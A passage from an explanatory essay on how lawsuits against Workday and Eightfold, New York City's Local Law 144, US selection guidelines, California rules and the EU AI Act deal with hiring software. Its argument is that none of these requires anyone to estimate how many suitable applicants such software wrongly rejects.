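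Beeler also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Attorney-client privilege covered them because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and the purpose was legal advice, not business use. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to run their tests under lawyers' direction to get the same protection. This could discourage learning, because a company that passes its test results to developers to improve the model may find it harder to argue that the tests were only for legal advice.

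The available data also have gaps. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's statement that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data from discovery don't include it. An employer can't compare a model's rejection rates for older and younger people if nobody recorded their ages.

If the plaintiffs eventually win, the court will have found that a feature excluded too many members of some group without a good enough reason. It could order Workday to change the feature or stop offering it. The finding would provide valuable evidence about the model as a whole, but very little about any one applicant.

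Courts in US discrimination cases sometimes have to decide what individuals lost. They usually ask whether the employer would have hired the person if it hadn't discriminated, not whether she would have done the job well. Sometimes they can't tell, because many rejected people competed for a few jobs. A court may then divide the total lost pay among the applicants. If discrimination cost a group ten jobs, each worth $50,000 in lost pay, and 100 of its members had applied, each applicant would get $5,000.

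This may be fair as compensation, but as training data it gives all 100 people the same label, a 10% chance of having been wrongly passed over. A model trained on those labels would learn to raise everyone's score a little without learning which ten to pick.

### Eightfold and the right to dispute a report

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik took a different legal approach when they sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. The case is now in federal court. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies on a law best known for regulating credit reports, but the law also covers reports that employers buy about job applicants, such as background checks. The plaintiffs say Eightfold secretly compiles such reports. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) describes an allegation that the company labels people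 with terms like "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications.

According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs need to show only that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that a score was biased or wrong. Damages for wilful violations run from $100 to $1,000 each, so a class of a million people could claim between $100 million and $1 billion without identifying anyone who was wrongly rejected.

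Eightfold denies the allegations. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the law doesn't cover software that analyses information for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it repeated that it doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). There appears to be no public ruling on the motion as of early December 2026. The plaintiffs' general approach has also lost some government support. FindLaw reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2024 that supported applying these rules to employers who use information gathered by third parties, but that the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

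If the plaintiffs win, applicants could learn that a report exists and challenge its contents. Kistler complained to the New York Times that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues". According to Fisher Phillips (2026), another law firm, an employer that wants to reject an applicant because of a consumer report must first give her a copy, and then tell her if it rejects her. She can dispute anything inaccurate, and the company that compiled the report normally has 30 days to investigate.

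This would remove the obstacle that stops most complaints, since people would know that software had assessed them. But a dispute only covers factual errors in the report. If the report says an applicant left a job in 2021 when she left in 2024, the company must correct it, and the model can score her again. If every fact is right and the model still underrates her, there is nothing to correct. In the notation used earlier, a dispute can repair X without supplying Y.

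### Selection rates in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known rule written specifically for hiring software. An independent auditor must check the software every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates ten business days' notice that it will use the software. The audit compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The employer must publish these ratios, but the law sets no minimum for them.

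The ratio doesn't account for who was suitable. In the example with groups A and B, the model advances 50 people from each, so the ratio is a perfect 1, even though the model wrongly rejects nearly four times as many suitable people from group B. The ratio can also be misleadingly low. Suppose group A has 225 suitable people and group B has 75, and the model advances 75 people from A and 25 from B, of whom 45 and 15 succeed. The model has found 20% of the suitable people in each group, but the ratio is 0.33.

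For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's real cut-off. If groups A and B are the same size and half of each scores above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if 80 of the top 100 applicants come from group A, an employer that interviews only those 100 would select people from group B at a quarter of the rate for group A. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, which can hide disparities in particular jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics.

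A state audit published in December 2025 called enforcement ineffective, citing misrouted complaints and superficial checks, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city had found only one in the same group. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines.

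### Validation under the US guidelines

The 1978 US guidelines on employee selection go further. If a test has an adverse impact on a group, the employer is supposed to stop using it or show that it is valid for the job. One way, which requires no outcome data, is to show that the test's content matches the work, as a typing test does for a typist. Another is to show that scores correlate with job performance, which employers often do using existing staff.

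Because a correlation among staff can understate how well a test works, the guidelines let employers correct for the narrow range of scores, but call for the uncorrected figure to be reported as well. For the Air Forces' pilots, the uncorrected figure would have been 0.18 and the true figure 0.64.

An employer could take one more step and use the corrected correlation to estimate its mistaken rejections. In the running example, it knows that it accepted 10% of applicants and that 60% of them succeeded. If test scores and performance both follow bell curves, each possible correlation implies a different number of suitable people among the 900 it rejected:

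| Correlation among all applicants | Implied mistaken rejections |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 400 |
| 0.43 | about 240 |
| 0.60 | about 140 |

A weaker test implies more mistaken rejections because, if the test does little to identify good people, a 60% success rate must mean that good people were common to begin with. Psychologists have published tables relating these quantities since 1939. The estimate is only as accurate as the corrected correlation, which depends on assumptions about people below the cut-off. Still, an employer with a validation study already has most of what it needs to make the estimate, and the guidelines don't require it to finish the calculation.

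Federal support for this approach is fading. Mills notes that an executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department argued that the employment commission's guidelines on the subject conflict with the underlying statute. Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that the doctrine remains lawful and that they will enforce it. Some states have passed their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment. Colorado replaced its broader AI act in May 2026, before the original took effect. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, reports that a federal court had already suspended enforcement in April.

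### Records, reasons and monitoring

Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep applications and data from automated decision systems for four years, though nobody has to analyse them. Almost every statistical method for estimating mistaken rejections needs the rejected people's applications and scores, so deleting them permanently prevents such estimates. Under separate privacy rules, due to apply to hiring decisions from January 2027, a business can in some cases avoid offering an opt-out from automated decisions if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. That could produce many more appeals, and perhaps some labels showing whether rejections were mistaken.

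For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has meant that a borrower refused by a US lender can learn the main reasons, such as a short employment history or too much existing debt. These reasons help her spot a factual mistake or improve her chances next time. The Act doesn't require the lender to find out whether people it refused for those reasons would have repaid.

The EU's AI Act, which classes hiring software as high-risk, comes closest to addressing the problem of missing feedback. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The provisions on monitoring, incidents and explanations depend on the same classification, so they are unlikely to help job applicants much before then.

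Under the Act, a vendor will have to collect and analyse data on how its system performs after release, including data from the employers who use it. This could give vendors feedback they hardly get now. Vendors must also state how accurate their systems are. If a system keeps learning in use, its vendor must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training, which is almost exactly the retraining problem. But the Act doesn't specify how to measure accuracy for people nobody hired, so a vendor could report accuracy only among accepted applicants and leave out every mistaken rejection.

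The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will rarely help. It covers deaths, serious damage and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Systematic discrimination might qualify, but an ordinary mistaken rejection would not. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Like the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit, this explanation may help someone decide whether to object.

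| Rule | What someone must measure or keep | Must anyone estimate mistaken rejections? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | No |
| US selection guidelines | Selection rates, and proof of validity if there is an adverse impact | No, but a validation study can support an estimate |
| California's employment regulations | Applications and automated decision data for four years | No |
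| US credit and consumer-report laws | Reasons for refusal and the accuracy of disputed facts | No |
| EU AI Act, once it applies to hiring | Accuracy, performance in use and feedback loops | Not explicitly |

Critics are largely right that these laws require selection rates or paperwork, and not an estimate of who was wrongly rejected. Lawmakers' choice is understandable, because an employer knows whom it selected and a regulator can check that rate, while an estimate of mistaken rejections depends on assumptions that an employer could choose to suit itself. A random check would need fewer assumptions. For example, a law could require large employers to interview a small random sample of the people their software rejects and report how many seemed suitable.

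Few employers would volunteer for this under present US law. If an employer calculated that it had wrongly rejected 240 people, most of them from one group, those people's lawyers could use the calculation against it. Connecticut has taken a small step towards rewarding employers that look for their mistakes. Since October 2026, employers there can't use their reliance on automated tools as a defense against a discrimination claim, but Mills notes that the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. It doesn't have to.
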